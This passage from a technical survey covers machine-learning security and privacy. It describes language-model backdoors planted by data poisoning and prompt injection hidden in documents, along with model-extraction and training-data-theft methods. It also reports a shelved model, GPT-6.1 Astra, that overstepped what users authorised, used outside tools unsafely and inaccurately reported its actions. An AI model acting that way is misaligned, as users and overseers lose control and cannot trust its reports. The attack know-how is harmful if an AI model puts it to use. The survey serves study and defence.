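An attacker could plausibly place 250 documents on the web, but would still have to get them past the developer's filters. The harm those documents could do is less clear. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex ones, such as making an agent misuse its tools in particular situations, would need more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training survives the safety training that commercial models go through. In a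 separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. The leading models of 2026 are also much larger than 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation.

Papernot points out that whoever commits first is usually worse off, and an attacker who plants a backdoor has to commit first. This gives defenders one advantage, since the developer can take their time searching the data and the finished model before anyone uses it.

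### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

With jailbreaks and prompt injection, the developer settles on a model before the attacker chooses an attack. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read while working for somebody else, such as a web page or an email. If the hospital used a language model to summarise referral letters, a letter could contain text that the model follows as an instruction. The user has done nothing wrong and may never see that text.

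Both attacks are hard to rule out because a language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and any documents as text. There is also no agreed equivalent of ε for prompts. Changing a word or two can alter what a request means, while rewording it completely can preserve the meaning, so a developer can't easily define the set of inputs on which the model must behave well.

Developers train models to refuse, filter inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious accounts. These defences stop many attempts, especially ones that resemble known attacks, but they are much less dependable against someone who can study the failures and try again. If a defence blocks 99 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 500 has a better than 99 per cent chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer. By 2025,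 researchers routinely used jailbroken models as tools. Souly and colleagues, for example, used some that year to write the harmful answers for their fine-tuning experiment.

A model's success rate against a fixed list of old attacks therefore overstates how safe it is. The time and money a capable attacker needed to break the defence are more informative, since current defences can do little more than increase both. A developer can also limit the damage by restricting which tools a model may use and requiring it to ask a person before it does anything risky. These limits depend on the model following them unless other software enforces them.

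### GPT-6.1 Astra and its authorised scope

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within such limits in tests even though nobody was attacking it. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October for use in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. It also showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

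These accounts all draw on a Wall Street Journal report and give no rates, so it is unclear how often the model overstepped or how serious the cases were. The tests did measure the right thing for a system that works with little supervision, because a user who asks it to fix a program can't list every action it must not take. She relies on it to ask when it reaches something she didn't mention.

Inaccurate reports by the model make the problem worse. The participants in the survey by Vafa and colleagues could at least see the answer they were generalising from. Someone who delegates a long task may see only the model's summary, and if it leaves out an unauthorised step, she will probably trust the model with more next time.

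The new model was also better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks, as OpenAI had wanted. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that finding the right balance remains difficult. A model that stops at every obstacle is of little use, but people put some obstacles there on purpose.

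## Does success or failure on one goal carry over to the others?

An owner who has met one of the three goals has no guarantee of having met another. One goal could guarantee another in six ways, and there is a counterexample to each:

| Case | Goal met | Goal missed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model trained with differential privacy and then published, such as VaultGemma | Privacy | Secrecy | Anyone can download the parameters, but they reveal very little about any one training sequence |
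| A commercial language model that recites its training text | Secrecy | Privacy | Customers never see the parameters, but they can read the text in the answers |
| A published rule, such as "refer every patient over 60 who has a fever" | Reliability | Secrecy | Anyone can work out the answer by hand, and so can anyone who wants a copy |
| A differentially private model that small alterations fool | Privacy | Reliability | The guarantee limits the effect of changing a training record, not of changing an input |
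| A published list of past patients, with the rule "give each new patient the diagnosis of the most similar one" | Reliability | Privacy | Anyone with the list can predict the answer, and can also read the records |
| A hidden model that misses every case of one rare cancer | Secrecy | Reliability | Nobody has copied it, but its diagnoses are still wrong |

A differentially private model can be as fragile as any other. For example, a training procedure could ignore the hospital's records and always produce the same 1,000 weights of size 0.1. Its epsilon would be 0, the strongest possible privacy guarantee, because no patient's record affects the result. An attacker could still shift the model's score by 1 by changing each input by 0.01.

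Differential privacy also doesn't require keeping the parameters secret. Its limit on privacy loss applies to the complete set of parameters, so it covers any calculation an attacker could run on them if they were published.

### From a copied model to inputs that fool it

Meeting one goal does not guarantee meeting another, but an attacker who defeats one often finds the next easier to defeat. For example, the copier who recovered the weights 2 and −2 and the bias −1 of a two-input model can use them to change the model's output. The input (0.6, 0) has a score of 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which is above zero, so the output is "yes". To lower the score, the copier reduces the first value, which has a positive weight, by 0.06 and raises the second, which has a negative weight, by 0.06. The new input, (0.54, 0.06), has a score of 1.08 − 0.12 − 1 = −0.04, so the output changes to "no".

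Changing both values by ε lowers the score by 4ε, so any ε above 0.05 is enough. The copier can calculate this on his own copy and send the owner only the finished input. He doesn't need the exact weights, since any copy with the same dividing line gives the same answer.

For a neural network, he can train a rough surrogate and hope that whatever fools the surrogate also fools the original. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tried this on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers for its customers. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits, and after 36 hours the service gave them access to a classifier with about 95 per cent accuracy. They could see only its labels. The attack went as follows:

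1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind. The researchers wrote 100 digits on a laptop trackpad.
2. Ask the target model to label them, and train a surrogate on the answers.
3. Make a new input from each old one by changing every pixel slightly, in the direction that most affects the surrogate's output for that label.
4. Have the target label the new inputs, retrain the surrogate, and repeat.
5. Use the surrogate's gradient to alter ordinary digits, and send these to the target.

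After six rounds the surrogate had 6,400 training inputs and classified only 67 per cent of test digits correctly, but MetaMind's classifier still mislabelled 78.7 per cent of the digits altered using it. A second surrogate, which started from 150 digits of the standard dataset, raised this to 84.2 per cent. In a similar test on traffic signs, a surrogate with 60 per cent accuracy worked about as well as, or better than, two with 71 per cent. An attacker can therefore succeed with an inaccurate surrogate, though a more faithful copy may still work better.

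The surrogate can also be a different kind of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the attack to pairs such as a decision tree and a support vector machine, another type of classifier. With 800 queries to each service, the attack caused error rates of 96.2 per cent on a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.9 per cent on one hosted by Google.

These rates are not a reliable estimate of the odds of fooling a commercial system today. The MetaMind figures come from small images of digits in which every pixel could change by 30 per cent of the range from black to white. At the larger settings, the classifier labelled most digits 4 or 8, so some of its errors may have come from spoiling the image. More recently, Crawford and colleagues found that larger alterations usually fooled retrained copies of a network too, but those copies shared the original's design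 and training data, which an outside attacker's surrogate would not. Attacks clearly still transfer between research models, but it is much less certain how often they succeed against a current commercial service with filters and account checks.

### From a copied model to its training data

Stealing a model helps less with membership inference than one might expect. Most membership inference attacks use only the model's loss on the record in question (Wen, Marchyok et al., 2024, *Privacy Backdoors*). If the hospital's interface returns full probabilities, the attacker can already calculate that loss. A perfect copy would give the same loss, though the attacker could then test as many patients as he liked without paying or being noticed. An imperfect copy may be worse than the original, because it may not reproduce the slight extra confidence that reveals that a patient's record was in the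 training data.

Having a model's parameters helps an attacker more when the interface returns less information. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on text that contained personal details, then ran the same attack with different access to its output. The AUC was 0.860 with full probabilities and 0.689 with only the five most likely tokens. Someone with the parameters always has the full probabilities, and can also compute the gradients that model inversion needs and confirm memorised text that the model would never produce in an answer.

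Sometimes someone deliberately puts private data in a model's parameters. *An Overview of Training Data Security Vulnerabilities*, a 2019 talk by Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Safta of Sandia National Laboratories, describes training software that secretly stores records in a decision tree. The software encrypts the records, turns them into digits, and writes these over the less significant digits of the tree's thresholds. For example, a threshold of 0.323750 becomes 0.329833, which hides the digits 9833 and hardly changes how the tree sorts patients.

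Hiding the parameters doesn't solve this problem, because someone copying the model can locate each threshold to within a millionth by repeated halving. Kegelmeyer and colleagues were still working on exact recovery at the time, but they concluded that a black box can't block this kind of theft. The software could also avoid using the thresholds. It could add made-up inputs to the training data, with labels that encode a private image bit by bit. The attacker could later send the model the same inputs and read the labels back.

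### From poisoned data to leaked data

Poisoning usually counts as an attack on reliability, because the attacker wants the model to misbehave. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that poisoning can also expose other people's records. The attacker adds records to the training data once, then only queries the finished model.

The idea is easiest to see in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a patient the most common diagnosis among the k most similar records. Suppose k is 3 and the attacker wants to know whether a certain diabetic patient is in the data. He adds two copies of her record, one labelled "diabetes" and the other "healthy", and a third record, almost identical to hers, also labelled "healthy". He then asks the classifier to diagnose a patient with her exact values.

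If the hospital has her record, the three nearest records are her own and the two exact copies, and "diabetes" wins by two votes to one. If it doesn't, the three nearest are all the attacker's, and "healthy" wins by two to one. As long as no other patient is as similar to her as the attacker's third record, the attacker can tell from the answer with certainty whether the hospital has her record.

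A neural network has no such tidy vote, but the same principle applies. Adding many correctly labelled copies of the record would be a mistake, because the model would then be confident about it whether or not the hospital had the original. Tramèr and colleagues added copies with a wrong label instead. These make the model doubt the right answer, so a single correctly labelled original has a large effect. They reported three results:

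| What the attacker wanted | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an image was in CIFAR-10 training data, with 8 added images | 7% true positives | 59% true positives |
| A person's gender in census-style records, with 16 added records per target | 1% true positives | 30% true positives |
| A random six-digit number in Wikipedia text, with 64 added passages | 9,018 guesses (median) | 230 guesses (median) |

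The true-positive rates are measured at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. For the six-digit number, the attacker also chose the text that came before it, which a real attacker could rarely do. The gain was smaller when the attacker controlled only the added passages.

The attack had the greatest effect on the records that had been safest. Adding a few mislabelled copies of an ordinary patient's record to the training data can make that record an outlier. An audit of an unpoisoned model may therefore understate the risk to typical patients.

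Cryptography doesn't prevent this attack either. Two hospitals can train a model together using a protocol that hides each one's records from the other, but a dishonest hospital can follow the protocol exactly and still choose which records to contribute. Tramèr and colleagues found that when the attacker supplied half of the training data, the error rate of membership inference on everyone else's records fell by a factor of eight.

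Differential privacy still protects patients here. Screening the data for poison should also help, so in this case work on reliability can benefit privacy.

### Tampered base models

An outsider can seldom add records to a hospital's own collection, which its staff have probably checked. Attackers have therefore turned to the pretrained models that developers download, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). Hospitals usually fine-tune a published language model on their notes rather than train one from scratch, and the publisher can alter the model's parameters beforehand so that the fine-tuning data leave stronger traces in it.

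Wen and colleagues tested this with a small clinical language model and real hospital notes, to which they had added records of invented patients with rare diseases. The attacker could only query the fine-tuned model. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, he identified 93.3 per cent of the target records that were in the fine-tuning data if he had tampered with the base model, and 2.4 per cent if he had not. He had to choose the targets before releasing the base model, but in another experiment the tampering also exposed records he had not chosen, raising the true-positive rate from 4.9 to 66.4 per cent. Each record appeared ten times in that experiment's fine-tuning data, which made it easier to memorise.

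Other attacks recover the training records themselves. For some units in a network, the gradient from a single record is a multiple of that record, so an update can store a copy of it in the parameters. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in a separate paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, prepared base models that preserve these copies until fine-tuning ends. They then reconstructed dozens of training examples, both images and text, from the final parameters. For simpler models, they used model extraction techniques to recover whole examples from queries alone. This is the most direct evidence that techniques for copying a model also help to steal its training data.

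Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, queried fine-tuned models of 3 billion to 32 billion parameters and recovered, word for word, up to 76.3 per cent of the prompts in 5,000 fine-tuning examples. When they knew the prompts' opening words, they recovered up to 94.9 per cent. The attack depends on a default setting in some popular training software, which trains the model to predict the users' prompts as well as the answers. Turning this off should remove much of the danger, but the model would lose whatever it would have learned from predicting the prompts.

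Training data can leak even when no records are shared. In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own computers and sends only parameter updates to a central server. In *From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a dishonest server supplied a tampered add-on component for fine-tuning and reconstructed 59 to 79 per cent of the training texts closely enough to preserve their meaning. The attack is designed to work even when cryptography lets the server see only the sum of the hospitals' updates.

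An attacker can also steal private training data by tampering with the software that comes with a model. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) argues that tampered parameters alone are bad at capturing random strings such as passwords, and shows that tampered code can find them during training. *RAGLeak* (2026) extends the threat to private documents that a model looks up while answering, which are not training data.

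All these results come from researchers attacking their own systems, and none shows how common tampered models are. Wen and colleagues suggest that developers publish checksums, short codes that show whether a file has been changed. A checksum would expose a stranger's altered copy of a well-known model, but would not help in the case Zhang and colleagues studied, where the original developer is the attacker.

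### From leaked data to a better copy

There is less evidence that stolen training data help someone copy a model. Zhang and colleagues argue that leaked prompts are valuable because a thief can rebuild the fine-tuning dataset by sending them to another powerful model or paying people to answer them. This is plausible, since good questions are often harder to collect than answers. But a model trained on the rebuilt dataset would do the same job without necessarily making the same mistakes.

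In the MetaMind experiment, the surrogate that started from standard digits reached 81 per cent accuracy, and the one that started from the researchers' own handwriting reached 67 per cent. A surrogate that started from random noise learned nothing useful, so realistic inputs evidently help. But the gap between 81 and 67 per cent doesn't measure the value of leaked training data, because the standard digits were test images, and there were 150 of them compared with 100 of the researchers' own.

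Jagielski and Papernot found that even all the training data would not let an attacker make an exact copy of a model. A data leak can therefore save an attacker money, but he needs the model's outputs to reproduce its particular errors.

### Is secrecy a sound defence?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. An army can change a key in minutes, but replacing a whole system takes far longer. Designers who follow this principle assume that attackers know how the system works, and they keep the secret part small and easy to replace.

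A model's parameters would make a poor secret key. Each answer reveals a little about them, and replacing them requires retraining, which may cost millions. Retraining might not help, because many inputs that fooled the old model would also fool the new one.

Defences with mathematical guarantees come closer to Kerckhoffs's ideal. Differential privacy lets the hospital publish its method, epsilon and parameters, and only the random noise drawn during training has to stay secret. For reliability, the certified radius of randomised smoothing holds against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier.

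Some developers who use differential privacy have implicitly relied on secrecy. The standard analysis of DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees the model after every training step. Real attackers usually see only the finished model, so developers supposed that the true leak was much smaller than the calculated limit, and some accepted an epsilon above 9. Feng and Tramèr tampered with a base model so that the finished model preserved evidence from the middle of training. The leak they measured stayed within the limit but came close to it, which removed the extra protection developers had assumed.

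The best reply to Kerckhoffs is that a defence can be useful without being unbreakable. An attacker who has the parameters can alter a digit after a single gradient calculation, whereas the attack on MetaMind, which was made without them, needed thousands of labels. Jagielski and Papernot note that each label may cost money and that requesting too many may get the attacker caught. Kegelmeyer and colleagues thought a black box could not stop a determined thief, but they still advised owners to reveal no more about a model than necessary and to think carefully before returning anything beyond the classification.

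Both positions are reasonable if the hospital treats secrecy as an extra protection. It should test its model against attackers who have the parameters, fix what it can, and then keep the parameters hidden. Secrecy can delay attackers, which helps reliability more than privacy because the hospital can use the time to find and repair a weakness before it harms many patients. A leaked diagnosis can't be undone, and it can embarrass a patient or lose her a job at any time in her life.

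## Does making a model reliable expose its training data?

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool, but can also make it easier to find out whose records it was trained on. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) ran membership inference attacks on classifiers trained with six defences against adversarial examples. For comparison, they attacked ordinary classifiers trained on the same data.

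### Records that stand out

Their basic attack amounts to the loss attack, with a threshold on the probability the model gives the correct label. A second version exploits the defence. The attacker alters the record to mislead the model, within the limit the defence was built for, and checks how probable the model still considers the correct label. That probability should stay high if the model trained on altered versions of the same record.

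Half of the records in each test came from the model's training data, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The best attack was right 57.4 per cent of the time against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and 75.7 per cent of the time against one trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues. The attacker's advantage over random guessing was therefore 3.5 times as large against the second classifier. The biggest increase, 4.5 times, was for a model trained on a small set of face photographs with a defence that uses proven limits on the model's answers. The advantage also roughly doubled for a classifier of smartphone motion readings, so the problem isn't confined to images.

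An ordinary model is trained to give the right answer only at each training record, while an adversarially trained model is trained to give it at all nearby values too. Suppose one of the hospital's diabetics has blood values typical of healthy people. An ordinary model can move the boundary between "diabetes" and "healthy" just enough to include her record. An adversarially trained model has to move it enough to include every set of values within ε of hers. Her record therefore changes the model's answers over a wider region, and leaving it out would change the model more.

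Song and colleagues tested how much individual training images affected their CIFAR-10 classifiers by retraining them six times, leaving out ten images each time. Leaving out an image generally changed the adversarially trained classifier's confidence on that image more than it changed the ordinary classifier's.

Adversarial training makes the classifier's predictions less stable around new images than around the images it was trained on. The adversarially trained classifier was right on 96.1 per cent of altered training images but only 46.6 per cent of altered test images. An attacker could exploit this gap without setting a threshold, by altering an image and guessing "member" if the classifier still labels it correctly. The attacker would be right about 96.1 per cent of members and 53.4 per cent of non-members, an average of 74.7 per cent, which is nearly as good as the best attack.

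The attacks also worked better when the model had trained against larger alterations:

| Largest change to each colour value in training | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy of the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 57.4% |
| 2/255 | 93.7% | 66.5% |
| 4/255 | 91.2% | 72.4% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 75.7% |

These are average accuracies, so they are a poor guide to how many people an attacker could name with confidence. The attack without a threshold wrongly labels 46.6 per cent of non-members as members. In the district where 10,000 of 100,000 people are patients, it would list about 9,600 patients and 42,000 other people. Song and colleagues did not report how many members an attacker could identify at a very low false-positive rate. They also chose each threshold to give the highest possible accuracy, while a real attacker would have to estimate it from shadow models. Their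 experiments are good evidence that adversarial training makes training records easier to distinguish from other records, but not that it lets an attacker identify particular patients reliably.

### When robust models do not leak more

The same paper contains evidence that the conflict is avoidable. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the three defences with proven limits leaked less than ordinary training. The best attacks on them were right 50.6 to 52.7 per cent of the time, compared with 57.1 per cent for the ordinary classifier. These models fitted their training data poorly, misclassifying more than a tenth of the images, so members did not look very different from non-members.

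To test that explanation, the researchers trained a network on only a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, few enough that the network could fit them closely even with one of these defences. This time the defence increased leakage, from 71.5 per cent to as much as 78.5 per cent.

A developer can also discourage close fitting directly. Song and colleagues added a penalty to adversarial training that keeps the model's raw scores for altered images statistically similar to its scores for ordinary ones. On Fashion-MNIST, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 68.1 to 78.7 per cent and lowered the attack's accuracy from 64.5 to 51.5 per cent. The resulting model was far more robust than the ordinary classifier and harder to attack with membership inference, but it was less accurate on unaltered images, at 87.0 per cent compared with 92.2. The penalty helped less on the face photographs, where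 it cut the attack's accuracy from 68.8 to 63.1 per cent, still well above the 55.9 per cent for ordinary training.

Another countermeasure divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This lowers the model's stated confidence without changing its predicted labels, and it reduced the attack's accuracy. But the information the attack uses is still in the model, and anyone with the parameters can undo the division.

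Song and colleagues left open whether the conflict between reliability and privacy is fundamental. Their Fashion-MNIST result suggests that it isn't, at least for membership inference. The leak occurs because a model handles altered versions of its training records much better than altered versions of new records. Developers have reason to close that gap even if they don't care about privacy.

### Features that an attacker can redraw

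Robustness may conflict with privacy in a different way when the attacker uses model inversion, which reconstructs what a class looks like instead of testing a single record. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied classifiers trained to recognise celebrities' faces. The attacker had each classifier's parameters and an image generator trained on photographs of other people. The researchers used an independent classifier to check whether each reconstructed face looked like the intended person.

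Designers of defences had assumed that a model leaks faces because it holds too much information about its training photographs. MID penalises information that passes from the photograph to the network's internal representations. BiDO penalises a measure of statistical dependence between the photograph and those representations. TL-DMI starts with a network trained on public images and trains only its later layers on the private photographs.

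Torp and colleagues present three experiments against this assumption:

- **Less dependence, same leak.** BiDO's published settings did not lower its own measure of dependence. With other settings, the measure fell from 71.7 to 2.2 in the first of the network's four stages, but the attack still reconstructed 81.5 per cent of the faces, compared with 78.0 per cent for the published settings.
- **Full memorisation, no usable faces.** They shuffled the names on the photographs, so that a network could fit them only by memorising each one. It reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on its training data, but the attack's reconstructions looked much less like the people in the photographs.
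- **Faces from unseen pixels.** They deleted 97.8 per cent of the pixels in every photograph before training, leaving about 1,100 of 50,000. The attack reconstructed 59.2 per cent of the faces, compared with 63.4 per cent for an undefended model of similar accuracy.

The first experiment is less decisive than it looks, because BiDO's measure stayed at about 72 in the network's last stage. The second experiment's result was almost certain, because shuffling gives each name a random mixture of people and leaves no single face to reconstruct. The third is the most informative. A generator that has learned what faces look like can fill in missing pixels, so a person's face can be reconstructed even when most of the photograph is hidden.

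Torp and colleagues propose that leakage depends on which features the model uses. If the classifier relies on the shape of the nose and jaw, each change the attacker makes to raise the score also makes the picture look more like the person. If it relies on faint patterns that people can't see, a higher score need not increase the resemblance. The features an attacker can redraw are therefore the visible ones, which are also hard to reverse with a small alteration.

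This predicts that defences against inversion should make models easier to fool, and the three defences fit the pattern. These are the results for one network design and 530 celebrities:

| Defence | Faces reconstructed | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Robust accuracy (changes up to 0.0005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 95.8% | 89.9% |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 92.8% | 84.7% |
| MID | 39.1% | 95.0% | 77.0% |
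| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 91.1% | 0.0% |

Across two sets of celebrities and two network designs, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts a model's reconstruction rate from its ordinary accuracy and its robust accuracy at three sizes of alteration. The formula accounted for roughly 95 per cent of the differences in leakage between models (R² of about 0.95). According to the formula, lowering the reconstruction rate by one percentage point meant losing between 0.31 and 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on the size of the alteration.

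A fit this close is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula has five adjustable numbers and the researchers had only 18 models to fit. The alterations were also extremely small. Every model, including the undefended ones, had a robust accuracy of zero at the usual limit of 8/255, so the researchers used limits of 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001 of the brightness range. Neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file are 1/255 apart, or about 0.004, so saving an altered picture would usually erase the smaller changes. The figures help indicate which features a model relies on, but they do not show that these defences reduced protection against realistic alterations, because the undefended models had none.

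### Training a model to use invisible patterns

A correlation among 18 models doesn't show that reliance on faint patterns causes privacy. To test this, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training:

1. Take a training photograph x of one person, y, and pick another person, y′, at random.
2. Find a tiny alteration δ that makes the current model more likely to mistake the photograph for y′.
3. Train the model to label the original photograph y and the altered one y′.

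With λ setting the weight of the second part, the parameters minimise the average of

ℓ(h(x; θ), y) + λ · [ the minimum, over allowed δ, of ℓ(h(x + δ; θ), y′) ]

Here the model learns to treat the alteration as evidence of who is in the picture, much like the classifier that Ilyas and colleagues trained on pictures of dogs labelled "cat". Ordinary adversarial training would instead label the altered photograph y, which teaches the model to ignore the alteration.

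The researchers trained ten networks and applied this method to a randomly chosen half. The attack reconstructed 84 per cent of the faces from the ordinary networks and 6.5 per cent from those using the method. In the main comparison, the method lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs only from 95.8 to 93.9 per cent. Robust accuracy with the method was zero for changes of up to 0.0005, and only 11.9 per cent when no value could change by more than a hundred-thousandth of the brightness range.

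This is much better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the training and assigned it at random. It shows that a developer can hinder these attacks by pushing a model towards patterns that people can't see. It doesn't show that adversarial training, which pushes the other way, makes an ordinary model leak more. Torp and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Mejia and others in which adversarial training made some previously unworkable inversion attacks succeed, but only on low-resolution images.

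### A stronger attack and a different judge

Torp and colleagues thought their rule would not apply to defences that only obstruct the attacker's search. One, NegLS, makes the model so overconfident that the attacker's gradients become nearly useless. Another, Trap-MID, plants a shortcut in the model that leads the search away from real faces. Neither defence has to change which features the model uses.

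The same three researchers tested these exceptions in Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. They made two simple changes to the standard attack, replacing the loss function and making the search steps ten times larger. Measured leakage on the first set of celebrities rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59 for every model except the one trained towards invisible patterns, where it did not change. The developers of NegLS had tried a new loss and larger steps only separately when they tested their own defence.

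Smith and colleagues also changed the judge. The usual judge is an ordinary classifier, which may itself rely on faint patterns, so they had an adversarially trained classifier score the same pictures:

| Model | Standard attack, usual judge | Stronger attack, usual judge | Standard attack, robust judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% |
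| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% |
| Adversarial training, changes up to 0.01 | 67.6% | 84.2% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial training, changes up to 0.031 | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% |
| Trained towards invisible patterns | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.2% |

The results for NegLS and Trap-MID show that an attack may fail only because the attacker searched badly. Heat maps of the gradients that the standard attack received from the NegLS model even outline the eyes, nose and mouth.

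The researchers then asked whether robustness predicts leakage for defences that had played no part in the original formula. Applied unchanged to 32 such models, the published formula had an R² of only 0.317. They next refitted it to 16 models, using the original three defences and undefended networks, and tested it on the same 32:

| Attack | Judge | R² on the 16 fitted models | R² on the 32 others |
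|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Usual | 0.818 | 0.598 |
| Stronger | Usual | 0.736 | 0.655 |
| Standard | Robust | 0.730 | 0.701 |
| Stronger | Robust | 0.672 | 0.740 |

With both changes, the typical error on the 32 models fell from 28 to about 16 percentage points. The relation therefore extends to defences that were supposed to be exempt, though it is much looser than one would expect from the original 0.95.

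Some of the improvement may also come from the choice of judge. The stronger attack alone raised R² on the 32 models only from 0.598 to 0.655. A judge trained to look for robust features will probably favour pictures taken from models that use them, which would strengthen the measured link between robustness and leakage whether or not people would recognise the faces. Smith and colleagues say that neither judge is the ground truth.

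The choice of judge matters most for adversarial training. Both adversarially trained models leaked less than the undefended one when measured with the usual judge, but more when measured with the robust judge. A third measure uses a face-recognition network to compute the distance between the reconstruction and the person's real photographs, with a smaller distance meaning a closer likeness. On these celebrities, it agreed with the usual judge's result. Under the strongest attack on each model, the distance was 0.71 for the undefended model and 0.76 and 0.83 for the two adversarially trained ones. On the second set of celebrities, however, reconstructions from the more mildly trained of the two were slightly closer than those from the undefended model. Testing whether people can recognise the reconstructed faces would help to settle the question. For now, there is good evidence that extreme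 fragility protects against inversion, and mixed evidence that adversarial training exposes more than ordinary training does.

Both papers come from one group at Dartmouth College, and the second reuses many of the first's trained models, so an independent replication would be valuable. Nearly all the experiments use faces, though the first paper also includes a test of its new training method on photographs of dogs. The attackers always had the model's parameters, which a clinic with only black-box access would not have. They also reconstructed what a class looks like rather than any particular photograph. Such a reconstruction matters much less for the hospital, because its classes are diseases.

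### Combining robustness with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits membership inference regardless of how the model is otherwise trained, so one way to resolve the conflict between reliability and privacy is to combine DP-SGD with adversarial training. *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private* (2022) studies this combination. The training procedure alters each record to increase the model's loss as much as possible within set limits, then runs the usual DP-SGD step on the altered records.

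The guarantee still holds under adversarial training. The altered record depends only on the patient's own record and on the current parameters, which the privacy accounting already covers. After clipping, her record still can't shift the sum of the gradients by more than C, so the limits on membership inference stay the same.

The model's performance suffers. DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter's gradient, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Adversarial training needs a larger network, and making the network four times as large doubles the length of the noise, while the clipped gradients still can't be longer than the clipping limit C. A small epsilon also stops a model from stretching its decision boundary around one unusual patient, as adversarial training would make it do.

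Researchers disagree about whether private training by itself makes a model easier to fool. Torp and colleagues cite two 2021 papers, by Tursynbek and others and by Boenisch and others, which found that aspects of DP-SGD can make models more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Zhang and Bu (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that this depends on the settings. With well-chosen settings and pretraining on public data, a CIFAR-10 model with an epsilon of 2 reached 90 per cent accuracy on ordinary images. Its accuracy on adversarial images, with each colour value changed by up to 4/255, was 69 per cent, 16 points higher than the non-private model's.

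That result shows that privacy doesn't have to make a model more fragile, but not that private training is a good defence against adversarial examples. Zhang and Bu stress comparisons with non-private models trained in the ordinary way, which are easy to beat. The strongest model that *Auto-ART* tested reached about the same robust accuracy, 70.7 per cent, against changes twice as large. The non-private model's score, 53 per cent, is also surprisingly high. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that Song and colleagues tested classified none of the altered images correctly, though the changes there were up to 8/255. Pretraining might explain the difference, or the attack might have been too weak.

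For the face recogniser, differential privacy would have to cover all of a person's photographs together. The second set of celebrities in the Dartmouth experiments had about 30 photographs of each person. If epsilon is 2 for one photograph, it is 60 for 30, which is too large to guarantee useful protection for that person's likeness.

### Where privacy and reliability help each other

Differential privacy can make a model more reliable against a small amount of poisoning, because it limits how much any one record, including a poisoned one, can change the result of training. If an attacker adds k records, the probability of any outcome can rise by a factor of at most e^(kε), apart from a small allowance that depends on δ.

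Suppose that training on clean data has a 1 per cent chance of producing a model that classifies a certain marked scan as healthy. With an epsilon of 0.1, ten poisoned records could raise that chance to at most 2.7 per cent. With an epsilon of 2, one record could raise it to as much as 7.4 per cent and two to 55 per cent, and the formula sets no limit for three. Souly and colleagues planted their backdoor with 250 documents. Limiting the increase to a factor of 2.7 for that many records would require an epsilon of 0.004, far below VaultGemma's 2. Clipping and noise might still weaken such an attack in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they would.

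Robustness can also protect the people who use a finished model. If every input within some distance of a patient's gets the same diagnosis, someone who sees only the diagnosis can't tell which of those inputs was hers. Robust Privacy, proposed in January 2026, builds on this idea. It concerns query privacy and doesn't protect the patients whose records the hospital used for training.

### Explanations that reveal records

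People can predict a model's answers better if they know what those answers depend on, so a hospital might return an explanation with each diagnosis. One common kind, the gradient, lists how much the output would change if each input value rose slightly. It can reveal how confident the model is even when the interface returns no probabilities.

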